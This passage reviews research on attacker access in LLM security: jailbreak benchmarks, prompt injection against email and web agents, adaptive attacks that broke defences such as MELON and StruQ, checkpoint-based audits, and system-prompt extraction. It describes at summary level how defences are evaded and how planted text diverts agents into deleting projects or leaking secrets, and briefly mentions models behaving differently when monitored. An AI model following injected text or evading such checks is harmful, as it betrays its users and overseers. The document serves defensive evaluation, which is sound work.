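Jailbreak research has already moved towards attacks that don't require the target's weights. Of the 34 jailbreak methods compared in *SoK*, 25 need only black-box access, three also use a surrogate model, and six need the target's weights. All six date from 2023 or 2024, and none of the eight methods from 2025 needs the weights. The reviewers chose these methods as representative, so the proportions are only a rough guide to the field. In 24 of the 34, the attacker repeatedly uses feedback from the target to improve the prompt, which a provider could interrupt by closing the account.

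*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with less access. The attacker sends one text prompt and sees one reply, with no access to the weights, system prompt, training data or safety filters, and cannot follow up or revise the prompt after a refusal. The benchmark also excludes images, tool use, data poisoning and changes to the weights. It uses 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories, and sends each to the model first as written and then reworked with known jailbreak techniques. Across eight models, the rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for the original requests to 18.65% for the reworked ones. Maple, Yucel and colleagues call this difference of 7.57 percentage points the resilience gap.

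All eight models are open-weight, so attackers can also run and retrain their own copies. The 18.65% figure applies only to an attacker who makes a single attempt, using a known technique, on a model that someone else deploys. It is also an average over 11 techniques, and an attacker who knew which one worked best on the model would do better.

The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, which implies an average near zero for the five larger ones. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. An attacker can always send the plain request, so the best attack must be at least as effective as that. For these models, either the jailbreaks were counterproductive or the judge made mistakes. Maple and colleagues suggest that some models may have failed to understand the reworked requests, or refused because the prompt looked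 like a jailbreak. They also found that their automated judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe.

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) records the attacker's access in 22 experimental agent studies that released code, prompts or data. Thirteen assume black-box access, three grey-box and five white-box, and one uses both black-box and grey-box attackers. The black-box label covers very different positions because it describes what the attacker knows about the model and leaves out what they can do to the rest of the system. In some of the 13 studies, the attacker only plants text in what a tool returns to the agent. In another, the attacker intercepts and rewrites messages between cooperating agents, which in a real company would probably require a break-in first.

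A jailbreaker sees how the model responds, but the sender of a malicious email may not see what the agent does with it. A study that lets the attacker refine an injection against the live agent therefore assumes feedback that many real senders lack, although a sender could practise on a similar agent of their own.

For corpus poisoning, *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026), a review of 43 publications, reports high success rates under black-box access. It adds that access, choice of model and origin of the data all affect an attack's severity, but that researchers have not systematically studied how these factors interact. The term "black-box" also doesn't specify whether outsiders can write to the corpus.

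Assumptions about training data vary just as much. When Moia and colleagues model a company that keeps its training data on its own premises, the attacker is an insider or someone who has compromised a developer's credentials or the company's security. Many backdoor studies assume the attacker already controls some of the data. Tampering studies assume an attacker who can change the model itself. For a closed model, this requires theft, inside access or, for limited changes, a fine-tuning service. Control studies treat the model as the adversary because of a concern, also raised by Baek and colleagues, that an agent may behave differently when someone is monitoring or testing it.

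| Type of study | Access usually assumed | Count from a review | Where real access can differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak benchmarks | Send prompts and read replies | 25 of 34 methods need only this (*SoK*) | Anyone can retrain an open-weight model; a provider can ban accounts |
| Prompt injection | Plant text that an agent reads | 13 of 22 agent studies, covering several kinds of attack, are black-box (Baek and colleagues) | The sender may get no feedback |
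| Corpus poisoning | Add documents to the retrieval corpus | None found | Outsiders may be unable to write to the corpus |
| Backdoors | Alter training data or supply the model | 20 of 32 older papers altered 10 to 30% of the data (Grosse and colleagues) | Few outsiders can alter that much, but many companies build on a supplier's model |
| Tampering | Change weights or activations | None found | Open to all for open-weight models, and to few for closed ones |
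| Control studies | The model itself is the adversary | None found | Not a question of outside access |

Studies also often leave unstated how much time they assume the attacker has. A test lasting one session cannot measure the advantage of an attacker who can wait for weeks. Chu sorted 116 papers on agent security by the part of the system under attack and by how long the attack takes. None of the benchmarks in these papers tested attacks that build up across sessions or lie dormant in a model's weights. Chu coded the papers alone and left out most conference talks and company advisories, so the gap may be smaller in practice. Baek and colleagues describe one benchmark, AgentLAB, that plants malicious memories in one phase and tests their effect in a later one.

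### The lack of a shared threat model

Differences like these would matter less if researchers stated their assumptions in a common form. Research on image classifiers came close to this, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. Attackers generally had white-box access to public models, could change each image only within a fixed limit, and worked on standard datasets. Public leaderboards ranked the defences. Researchers who attack language models often have black-box access to a company's product and can write any prompt, and their settings vary from paper to paper.

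Outsiders can't tell why a deployed system's results changed, because they see only the combined result of the model and any filters around it. In 2023, researchers developed attacks on open models that also worked on the largest commercial ones. Some companies' later systems resisted those attacks. The models themselves may have become more robust, or the companies may have added a filter that detects the published attacks but misses new ones. Someone with the weights could check by testing the model alone.

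Researchers often can't choose how much access they have. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators' access to leading systems is often limited to a black-box interface and dependent on the developer's discretion. Some bodies, including CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, have had deeper access, but evaluators have rarely been able to start more than a few weeks before launch. A paper's threat model may therefore reflect the access its researchers could get, even if real attackers have more or less.

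The attacker's goal varies too. Maple and colleagues note that some jailbreak benchmarks score each response as harmful or not, while another also rates how specific and convincing it is. For agents, Baek and colleagues distinguish changing the model's response, changing what the agent decides to do, and causing a verified change in the outside world. Studies report all three as attack success rates. If an email assistant drafted a message to the attacker but never sent it, the attack would count as a success by the first measure and a failure by the third.

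*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* recommends open models, narrower tests, public leaderboards, and interfaces through which companies keep a fixed version of a model available to researchers. It also raises the objection that real attackers rarely face a model alone, since companies add filters and monitor use, and that simple rewordings people found by hand have broken leading models after automated attacks missed them. Standard tests on open models would make defences easier to compare, but testers would still have to attack a commercial product with its filters and monitoring switched on to estimate how often attackers will succeed against it.

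## Experiments on how much an attacker knows about the defences

Suppose the company with the email assistant installs a detector that screens incoming mail for hidden instructions. One sender doesn't know about the detector, another has read its documentation, and a third can send test messages and see which ones get through. All three can send the assistant the same text, but they may succeed at very different rates. Most published tests compare an attacker who has none of these advantages with one who has several and many more tries, so a jump in the success rate doesn't show which advantage caused it.

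### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In the best-known comparison of this kind, *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, two against jailbreaks and ten against prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, tested against either a fixed list of known attacks or an automated search not adapted to the defence.

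The study covers white-box access and two kinds of black-box access, one in which the attacker sees only the finished output and one in which the attacker also sees the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs.

The researchers used four kinds of search, all of which propose attacks, score them and revise the best ones. They ran gradient search against only one defence because they consider it unreliable on text. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, an attacking model had five rounds to improve each attack and 32 separate sessions per test case. In evolutionary search, a language model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts, with a limit of 800 queries per case. The fourth was a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

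The table gives the main results of the automated searches.

| Defence | How it works | Search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with special delimiters | Evolutionary | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Evolutionary | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a safety prompt optimised against known attacks | Reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
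| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against harmful requests | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Evolutionary | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Evolutionary | About 90% or more |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | Evolutionary | 71% |
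| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares its actions | Evolutionary | 95% |

Ten of the 12 defences failed in about 90% of cases or more. PIGuard did better, but an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it. The figure for Data Sentinel instead measures how well the model performed the task that the attacker had substituted for the user's. With Data Sentinel, the model performed that task about as well as a model with no defence.

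The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so errors by an automated judge are unlikely to explain the results. But the benchmarks differed between defences, so the percentages can't be used to rank them. Nasr and colleagues also left out systems that fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because injected text could not have changed the plan in most of their test cases. *The Attacker Moves Second* is therefore strong evidence against prompts, training and detectors as they stood in 2025, but provides little evidence about controls outside the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a protocol for testing such controls, in which the attacker knows the policy that determines which actions the agent may take.

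### Separating access, adaptation and effort

In most of these comparisons, the attacker gained several advantages at once. The fixed attacks had no feedback and no second try. The evolutionary search made up to 800 queries and read the agent's output after each one. Against detectors, it also received the detector's confidence score, which someone sending a malicious email would probably never see. The reinforcement learning attacker received the methods section of the paper that described each defence. Against Data Sentinel, its score also depended on how likely a model was to repeat the secret key, which an outsider could not calculate.

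The results for undefended models show how much an attacker gains from effort and feedback alone, since there is no defence to know about. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence, a fixed attack worked in 30% of cases and the evolutionary search in 100%. With Spotlighting, the rates were 28% and 99%. The search added about 70 percentage points in both conditions, so nearly all of Spotlighting's apparent failure on this model came from replacing a fixed attack with a search rather than from knowledge of the defence.

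GPT-5 Mini was more resistant. The fixed attack never worked on it. The search succeeded in 75% of cases with no defence, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard, so a defence that made no practical difference on Gemini gave partial protection here. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

The study's cleanest test of attacker knowledge used MELON, a defence that runs the agent once normally and once with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If both runs lead to the same action, MELON treats the action as caused by the outside text and raises an alarm. The evolutionary search succeeded in 76% of cases against Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, when the researchers did not disclose that MELON was in use, and in 95% when they supplied the MELON paper and the details of the implementation.

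Knowing the defence's design therefore let the attacker succeed in about four-fifths of the cases that had resisted the search. On a benchmark of 80 cases, the 19-point difference is about 15 cases. It comes from one defence on one model, and Nasr and colleagues report that results vary a lot between runs of the search, so the true effect could be noticeably smaller or larger. The uninformed attacker's 76% success rate still matters more to anyone relying on MELON, because keeping the design secret would have stopped only about a quarter of the attacks.

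The human contest supports the same conclusion. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that people and the evolutionary search both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with 800 queries. Nobody had told the participants which defences they might face. Nasr and colleagues describe the participants' information and feedback as limited, but participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked, which real senders of malicious text rarely can.

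The comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario while the search had a single run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The success rate per submission was also far below 100%. Against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 11.1% with no defence and 0.4% with MELON.

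### Experiments that change one thing at a time

Later experiments hold more of the conditions fixed. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) compares an attacker who chooses attacks by the risk they pose to the model alone with one who takes the defence into account, giving both the same number of test queries. With 16 queries each, the risk remaining after the defence on Gemma 3, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.57 for the first attacker and 0.87 for the second. On Gemma 4 it was 0.48 and 0.64, and on Qwen 3.8 it was about 0.04 for both. Raising the number of queries from four to 16 changed the results on the Gemma models by less than 0.04, a much smaller effect than that of knowing about the defence.

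Seeing the system's responses can help an attacker as much as knowing about the defence. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) tests a defence for groups of AI agents that work together on medical cases. Fixed attacks designed around each step of the defence succeeded in 3 to 14% of cases. An attacker who didn't know about the defence, but rewrote the planted text after seeing each answer, succeeded in 27 to 35%. Part of this gap is unrelated to the defence, because the second attacker also did better without it (54 to 84%, compared with 19 to 52% for the fixed attacks). But an evaluation that tested only the informed, fixed attacks would have underestimated the risk several times over.

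Feedback alone had a smaller effect in *CoER* (2026), which allowed at most three injections per case. A trained attacker succeeded in 38.8% of about 1,200 cases when it could see its earlier attempts and the agent's responses, and in 29.6% without any feedback. Three injections give the attacker little chance to learn, so the difference could well be larger in a longer attack.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) keeps the attacker's access fixed and varies the number of tries. The attacker tried to make a model that sorts security alerts dismiss real attacks as harmless, and saw only the model's verdict after each try. The attacker succeeded on 22% of alerts at the first try and 56% within eight tries. These percentages cover only 27 of the 46 alerts, because the model had already dismissed the other 19 without any interference.

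Knowledge seems to matter most when a defence checks for one specific property and the attacker can't learn about the check by trial and error. An attacker who gets feedback on attempts against the defence can discover much of the same information, which may be why the uninformed search did so well against MELON. Known strategies can also substitute for skill. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), a database of them helped a weaker attacking model more than a stronger one.

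The same paper gives a more recent measure of what an attacker can achieve with few queries. Its attacker broke six of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 queries, while an existing automated attack broke two. Nasr and colleagues used the same benchmark for most of their prompt-injection tests. In the 2025 experiments, half of the successful attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro needed no more than 13 queries. The attacks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that an attacker with few queries now faces harder targets.

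Defence papers now often include an informed attacker, but they usually give that attacker feedback as well. In *AttriGuard* (2026), the attacker receives a description of the defence, sees which actions it blocked and has 200 tries per case. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) compares an attacker who knows nothing about the defence and uses one fixed design with an attacker who knows the defence's prompts and decision rules and learns from its responses. These are sensible tests of whether a defence holds, but they can't show how much protection secrecy gave it. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) controls for two other factors by giving competing jailbreak techniques the same access and the same number of queries.

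### Attackers who hold the training checkpoints

An attacker can also know how a defence was developed. Developers who fine-tune a model to resist prompt injection usually save intermediate copies of it, called checkpoints. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025; first released as *Alignment Under Pressure*) gave the attacker these checkpoints as well as the final weights. The paper describes this attacker as an auditor, since outsiders rarely have access to checkpoints.

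They tested StruQ and a related method, SecAlign, on three small open-weight models from 2024 or earlier. A standard gradient attack on the finished model succeeded in 6% of 50 cases against Llama 3 8B with SecAlign. Working through the checkpoints in turn before attacking the finished model raised success to as much as 96% against SecAlign and 100% against StruQ. Giving the standard attack the same total number of steps barely helped, so the improvement came from the extra information rather than the extra computing. In these tests, the attack only had to make the model print a harmless word. On a second dataset with more varied instructions, the attack succeeded in 80% of 20 cases with the checkpoints and 15% without them.

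Yang and colleagues then tested an attacker who had the original and defended models but not the checkpoints. This attacker approximated the missing checkpoints from the two sets of weights and succeeded in 18 of 20 cases (90%). With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. Anyone can get both sets of weights if the developer publishes them, so the 6% figure reflected one weak search rather than what a white-box attacker could do.

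An attacker without the target's weights could also benefit. The researchers developed a single attack on their own defended copy of Llama 3 8B and used it unchanged on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a separately released model with a newer version of the defence. It worked in 63.9% of cases, while an attack developed by the standard method never worked. Attacks developed on Mistral and Qwen models also failed every time, which suggests that the advantage depends on the attacker having a model closely related to the target. Attackers can easily find one if a company builds its email assistant on a published model, but if the company uses a closed model, related models may not exist outside the developer.

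Yang and colleagues argue that developers should run this kind of audit before release, because the checkpoints already exist and the audit takes few extra resources. Later results support them. Nasr and colleagues reached a 96% attack success rate against a larger MetaSecAlign model by searching with ordinary text and no checkpoints. Their attack was more realistic, but the audit had already found the weakness by using the extra information in the checkpoints.

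### Limits on computing and on unnatural text

A tester can instead restrict the attacker. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) require attacks to resemble ordinary text and measure the computation needed to produce them. The attacker sends one message and cannot remove the system prompt or write the start of the model's reply. They allow white-box access, although only one of the five attacks they test needs it.

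They measure naturalness with perplexity, which is high when a text contains unlikely combinations of words. Their version looks at pairs of neighbouring tokens. It estimates how likely token *w* is to follow token *v* by counting how often that happens in a large collection of text:

P(w | v) = number of times *w* follows *v* ÷ number of times *v* appears

A small correction keeps the probability of unseen pairs above zero. For a stretch of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs, the perplexity is

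(1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7)

where P₁ to P₇ are the probabilities of the seven pairs. If every pair had a probability of one in 100, the perplexity would be 100. The filter rejects a message if any stretch exceeds 38,276, a limit that lets through 99.9% of ordinary text.

Boreiko and colleagues sent 300 harmful requests to each of ten open-weight models from 2023 and 2024. With no filter, the strongest attack succeeded in 89% of cases on average. With a filter, it succeeded almost never if the attacker ignored the filter, and in 82% of cases if the attacker designed the attack to pass it. Knowledge of the defence made a far larger difference here than in the MELON experiment. The uninformed attack produced strings that the filter could easily recognise, and it received no feedback when the filter rejected them.

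The defence gave some protection that the average doesn't show. On Llama 2 7B, the same attack's success rate fell from 82% to 63% after adaptation, and a stricter filter kept it to about 25%. But the stricter filter would also reject one ordinary message in twenty. Even the lenient version rejected 69% of the test requests when they were translated into Finnish and 29% in German, though none in Chinese. A company with international customers might therefore not be able to use it.

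Boreiko and colleagues also compared their filter with one that uses the language model itself to judge whether text is natural. In a smaller test on Llama 2 7B, the informed attacker succeeded in 62% of cases against either filter, but needed 4.5 times as much computing against the second. A tester who stopped at a fixed computing budget might have wrongly concluded that the second filter was safer. A typical attack took about 2.3 × 10^17 arithmetic operations. A chip that performs 10^14 useful operations a second would finish in about 40 minutes, which would deter few people who were willing to run an attack.

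### The same attacks on closed and open models

Comparisons between closed and open-weight models can also confuse the effects of access with those of other differences. Hong, Wu and colleagues address this in a "systematisation of knowledge" (*SoK*) paper. They reviewed 272 studies, then ran the same 16 black-box attacks on 11 models, using the same 100 harmful requests. They reached six models only through an interface and ran the other five themselves. The first group includes DeepSeek V3, whose weights are public, so the division reflects how the researchers used the models more than what attackers could obtain.

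The attacks produced harmful answers in 26.5% of cases on the first group and 36.8% on the second. The two groups already differed before any attack, so this gap doesn't by itself show that closed models resist jailbreaks better.

| Share of harmful requests | Reached through an interface | Run by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Answered harmfully without an attack | 10.3% | 36.0% |
| Plus: newly harmful after the attack | 20.4% | 21.2% |
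| Minus: harmful before the attack but not after | 4.2% | 20.3% |
| Answered harmfully after the attack | 26.5% | 36.8% |

(The second column of figures is off by 0.1 because of rounding.) The attacks created new harmful answers at almost the same rate in both groups. The open models complied much more often before the attacks, and the attacks often reduced their harmful answers, apparently because small models couldn't understand disguised requests. Ministral 8B answered 55% of the plain requests harmfully, but only 25% of the disguised ones.

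The open models refused only 64% of the plain requests, so there were fewer refusals to overcome, and the similar rates of new harm don't necessarily mean that the two groups resisted equally well. New harmful answers come to about 23% of the initially refused requests for the first group and 33% for the second. Hong and colleagues warn against attributing the differences to access, because the models also differ in size, safety training and how their providers serve them.

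The five models that the researchers ran themselves allow a better test of access, because white-box and black-box attacks can be compared on the same model. Four attacks that need white-box access succeeded in 42% of cases on average, compared with 37% for the 16 black-box attacks. The strongest white-box attack beat the strongest black-box one on four of the five models. The exception was Qwen3 8B, where the strongest black-box attack succeeded in 97% of cases and the strongest white-box attack in 78%.

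Knowing which attack works best on the target made a bigger difference than having the weights. GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers in 4.7% of cases on average, but in 41.8% under the most effective attack. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 11% and 68%. An attacker can find the most effective attack by trying all 16. The attacker's tools also matter. One jailbreak method uses a second language model to write the attack, and its success rate against Qwen3 8B ranged from 27% to 61% depending on which model wrote it.

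### Whether a system prompt can stay secret

Many deployed systems rely on instructions in a system prompt that users are not supposed to see. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a tester would assume that the attacker has read the prompt. This assumption is more realistic if people can easily get the model to reveal it.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, built an agent that tries to extract a model's system prompt by questioning it through an ordinary chat interface. In January 2026 they tested it on 41 commercial models, with up to 20 attempts per model and no prior knowledge of the prompts. They report success on all 41, but they counted an extraction as successful when repeated attempts gave similar answers, which measures consistency rather than accuracy. Only one model (2%) revealed its prompt word for word. Another 29% revealed detailed rules, and 68% revealed little more than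 a basic identity and general guidelines.

Some of those answers may not have come from a system prompt. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to training on other models' output. A model that has learned to describe itself a certain way would give the same description every time, whether or not it had hidden instructions. Real attackers face the same uncertainty. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) points out that, unlike a jailbreaker, who can see whether an attack worked, someone extracting a prompt can't directly check whether the text is genuine.

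Tests with known prompts give firmer evidence. Zheng and colleagues wrote a system prompt, gave it to four leading models, and compared it with what the agent recovered, scoring similarity in meaning on a scale where identical texts get 1. The average score was 0.72 with no protection, 0.68 when the prompt told the model not to reveal it, and 0.59 when the prompt also described the extraction techniques to watch for. On Gemini CLI, a coding assistant whose prompt is public, the agent scored 0.87. These scores don't measure the share of the text recovered, since any two prompts for similar assistants would resemble each other. But they do show that an ordinary user can often learn roughly what a system prompt contains, and that telling the model not to reveal it makes little difference.

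Exact secrets such as passwords are a harder target, and whether an attack succeeds depends heavily on how long it is allowed to run. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secret codes in a system prompt and tested nine arrangements of defences on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters off. The attacker could only chat with the system, but learned from each round of ten attacks. Most of the authors work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

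Deep and colleagues extended their tests of five defences beyond 25 rounds, when several still looked sound, and all five failed. One, which placed security rules at both the start and end of the prompt, had leaked only a fragment of its instructions by round 25 but leaked the secrets in round 277, after about 2,770 attacks. The other four, each used alone and without an output filter, failed between rounds 39 and 247. The leaks came suddenly after long periods with almost no progress, so the early rounds gave little sign of them. A company that watches for suspicious accounts would have a good chance of stopping an attack that long, but the experiment included no monitoring.

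A filter that blocks any response containing text from the system prompt did not leak once in 15,000 attacks, either alone or combined with other defences. This result is weaker than it looks because the filter and the program that scored the attacks both searched for exact matches. If the model had translated the text or spelled it out letter by letter, the filter would have let it through and the scorer would have recorded no leak. The attacker would also have scored zero for its best approach, so it would have had no reason to pursue it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs miss encoded and reworded leaks.

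They conclude that every defence relying on the model itself eventually broke, but one of their results complicates this. When they combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, and the worst leak scored too low to have included any of the three codes. Several weak defences together therefore protected the secrets from exact disclosure for 500 rounds. Their most reliable advice, which doesn't depend on either result, is that developers should keep passwords out of the prompt and leave operations that need them to separate software, because a model can't reveal a password it never receives.

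## Experiments on attackers who can only plant content

Unlike a chat user, the sender of a malicious email must write the text in advance, can't follow up if the assistant doesn't comply, and must wait for an employee's request to bring the email into the assistant's input. Researchers have tested such attackers in two main settings: indirect prompt injection, through web pages or tool output (such as the results of an email search), and corpus poisoning. The results depend on the attacker's access to the model, how much of the page or corpus they can write, what they know about the user's request, and whether they learn the outcome.

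### Access to the model and knowledge of the task

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) separately varied the attacker's access to the model and knowledge of the user's task. It used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent's working environment. In each of four settings (office work, banking, travel booking and Slack messaging), it paired each of five user tasks with each of four attacker goals, for 80 pairs in total. A program inspected the simulated accounts and mailboxes to check whether the agent had done what the attacker wanted.

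The white-box attacker used the gradient to choose the planted text. The black-box attacker had GPT-5 write the text and revise it after reading the agent's reply and tool calls. Each attacker either knew the exact task and tailored the text to it, or produced one text meant to work across many tasks. All of them knew the agent's tools and prompt format, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle.

| Target | Attack | Success when the attacker knows the task | Success when the attacker doesn't |
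|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model | Black-box search | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | White-box search | 23.0% | 24.1% |
| GPT-5 | Black-box search | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5 | White-box attacks built on small open models | Under 1% | Under 1% |

On Qwen3-4B, the black-box attacker succeeded 45.2% of the time, and the white-box attacker, who had more access, succeeded 24.1% of the time. The inclusion argument still holds because it concerns the best possible attack under each kind of access. Someone who holds the Qwen weights can run the black-box search on their own copy, so the best attack with the weights succeeds at least 45.2% of the time. The 24.1% is the success rate of one search method, which follows the gradient to pick changes to the text. Hofer and colleagues also ran a version that picked the changes at random. In two of the four settings, the random version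 succeeded in about 33% of cases and the gradient version in about 25%, so the weights had given the white-box attacker almost no useful guidance.

The GPT-5 results agree with the inclusion argument, since an attacker who could query GPT-5 did better than one who had only the weights of a small Qwen model. Anyone can download those weights, and they don't give white-box access to GPT-5, so the attacker who could also query GPT-5 had strictly more access.

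To study transfer more closely, Hofer and colleagues took 20 pairs for which a white-box attack had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried the same text on seven other models. It worked in 22 to 36% of cases on larger Qwen models, up to 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and less than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They cite a similar result from a public contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, where 95 attacks that worked on a Qwen model failed on every closed model. Their transfer test covers only gradient-based attacks built on a single small model. Readable text found by black-box search might transfer better, but they give no figures for that.

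The 5% success rate on GPT-5 is an average over all runs. The attack built without knowledge of the task succeeded at least once on 30% of the 80 pairs, and the tailored attack on about 14%. The researchers describe this as success within four attempts, but each attempt must include more than one run of the agent, because four single runs at an average of 4.7% could break at most 18.8% of the pairs. The researchers built each attack four times and ran each version six times, so the 30% evidently counts a pair as broken if any of up to 24 runs succeeded. A stranger could easily send a company 24 emails, though someone might notice.

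On average, the attacker did no worse without knowing the task, but still knew what kind of work the agent did. The researchers had developed the general-purpose text on office, banking and Slack tasks. On GPT-5, the text never worked on the travel tasks, which they had not used to develop it.

The attacker's choice of model mattered more. When the weaker GPT-5-mini wrote the planted text, the general-purpose attack's success rate fell from 45.2% to 10.7% on Qwen3-4B and from 4.7% to 0.4% on GPT-5. A test that uses a weak or uncooperative model to write its attacks can make the target look about ten times safer than it is.

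The black-box attacker also read the agent's full reply and every tool call after each attempt. A real sender could get such feedback only by practising on a replica of the agent, so the 5% figure applies to a sender who also has a GPT-5 account and a good guess at how the company set up its assistant.

### Owning a website and posting on it

Experiments on agents that browse the web differ in how much of a page the attacker controls. In several early studies, the attacker owned the whole site or could add pop-ups and form fields to it. Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *WASP*, object that such an attacker often has no need to hijack an agent, because someone who controls the form on a shop's checkout page can collect card numbers from every visitor, human or not. This objection applies to attackers on otherwise honest sites, but it doesn't cover every case, since the owner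 of a malicious site might use a visiting agent to reach the user's email or files elsewhere. Raff and colleagues made the same kind of objection to white-box attacks on medical scans.

The attacker in WASP has an ordinary account on a copy of GitLab, a site for managing software projects, or on a forum modelled on Reddit. They can post and comment but cannot change the page layout or other people's posts. Evtimov and colleagues wrote 21 goals for this attacker, such as deleting a project, giving an outsider access to it or changing the user's email address. They combined each goal with two simple user requests and two styles of planted text, for 84 tests per agent. People wrote the planted text once, and it was never adapted to the agent.

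The researchers recorded two success rates. A language model judged whether the planted text had diverted the agent from the user's request, and fixed rules checked whether the agent had completed the attacker's goal. Across the agents and defences tested, attacks diverted the agent in 17 to 86% of cases but reached the goal in only 0 to 17%. Both rates were highest for an agent based on OpenAI's o1, which was diverted in 72 of 84 tests and completed the attacker's goal in 14.

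Many of the diverted agents failed to complete the attack because, for example, they clicked on the wrong element or drifted back to the user's request. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence". The same agents completed only 2 to 21% of a standard set of ordinary tasks on the two sites, so their failure to carry out an attack is little evidence of resistance. All the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and agents have since become far more capable. A low rate of completed attacks from that period is no reassurance about a current agent, unless newer models are also harder to divert.

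Knowing the user's request clearly helped the attacker in the WASP experiment. Text that mentioned the request diverted an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 50% of cases, while general text did so in 32%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 23% and 7%. In the AgentDojo experiment, attackers who didn't know the task did as well as those who knew it, probably because the AgentDojo attackers searched for a text that worked on many tasks, while the WASP attacker only deleted the reference to the request from a fixed text. There were too few completed attacks to compare (three of 84 against none for Claude, and one each for GPT-4o).

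### What happened when researchers strengthened the WASP attacks

Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) report in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* that the original attacks already fail on recent models. A tester who reused them would find almost no risk.

The researchers kept the 12 GitLab goals and rewrote the planted posts. If an attack failed, another model could read the agent's reasoning and revise the post, for up to five rounds. Against Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, the strengthened attacks succeeded in 17% of cases (about two of the 12 goals) with no defence and 8% (about one goal) when the system prompt warned the agent about instructions in web pages. The researchers report a spread of eight percentage points around each rate, so it's unclear from this test whether the warning helped. They describe both rates as lower bounds, since better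 attacks could raise them.

Two features of the strengthened test favour the attacker. First, the attacker sees the agent's reasoning, which a person posting on GitLab normally would not. Second, the user's request makes the agent read the issue description to decide what to comment, whereas in the original test it could comment without reading the planted text. This second change gives the attacker no extra access, but a real attacker would have to rely on luck for the user to make such a request. To estimate real risk, an analyst would have to multiply the 17% by the share of requests that make an agent read a stranger's post closely, which WASP doesn't measure.

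Nikolić and colleagues base their proposed defence on a much more pessimistic assumption, that an attacker can fully control any model that reads the attacker's text. They therefore keep the text away from the agent, which sees labelled blanks where users have posted content. If the agent needs to know what a blank contains, a second model without tools reads the text and returns only a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. None of the strengthened attacks succeeded against this defence.

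The guarantee does not cover an attacker who owns the site, and it depends on correct labels for everything that outsiders can write. Labelling errors are likely if site owners don't label the content themselves. When a model inferred the labels from page structure, it missed 8.5% of the groups of untrusted elements on GitLab and 5.8% on Booking.com, though none on Reddit. In a test that left the most relevant element exposed, 6% of attacks succeeded. Even with perfect labels, an attacker may be able to falsify a yes-or-no answer. The researchers describe a case in which the agent asks whether a project is the one the user named, gets a false "yes", and invites a colleague to the wrong project.

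### An attacker who sees only successes

An attacker who sees only how often an attack works is more plausible than one who gets no feedback or one who reads the agent's reasoning. For example, someone who plants a false payment instruction can't see the agent's refusals but can count the payments that arrive. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark around this attacker, who can write to at least one place the agent reads but doesn't know the user's request or which defence is running. After each attempt, the attacker learns only for how many of a set of user requests the attack succeeded. A language model then uses that count to rewrite the planted text, and the process repeats for six rounds.

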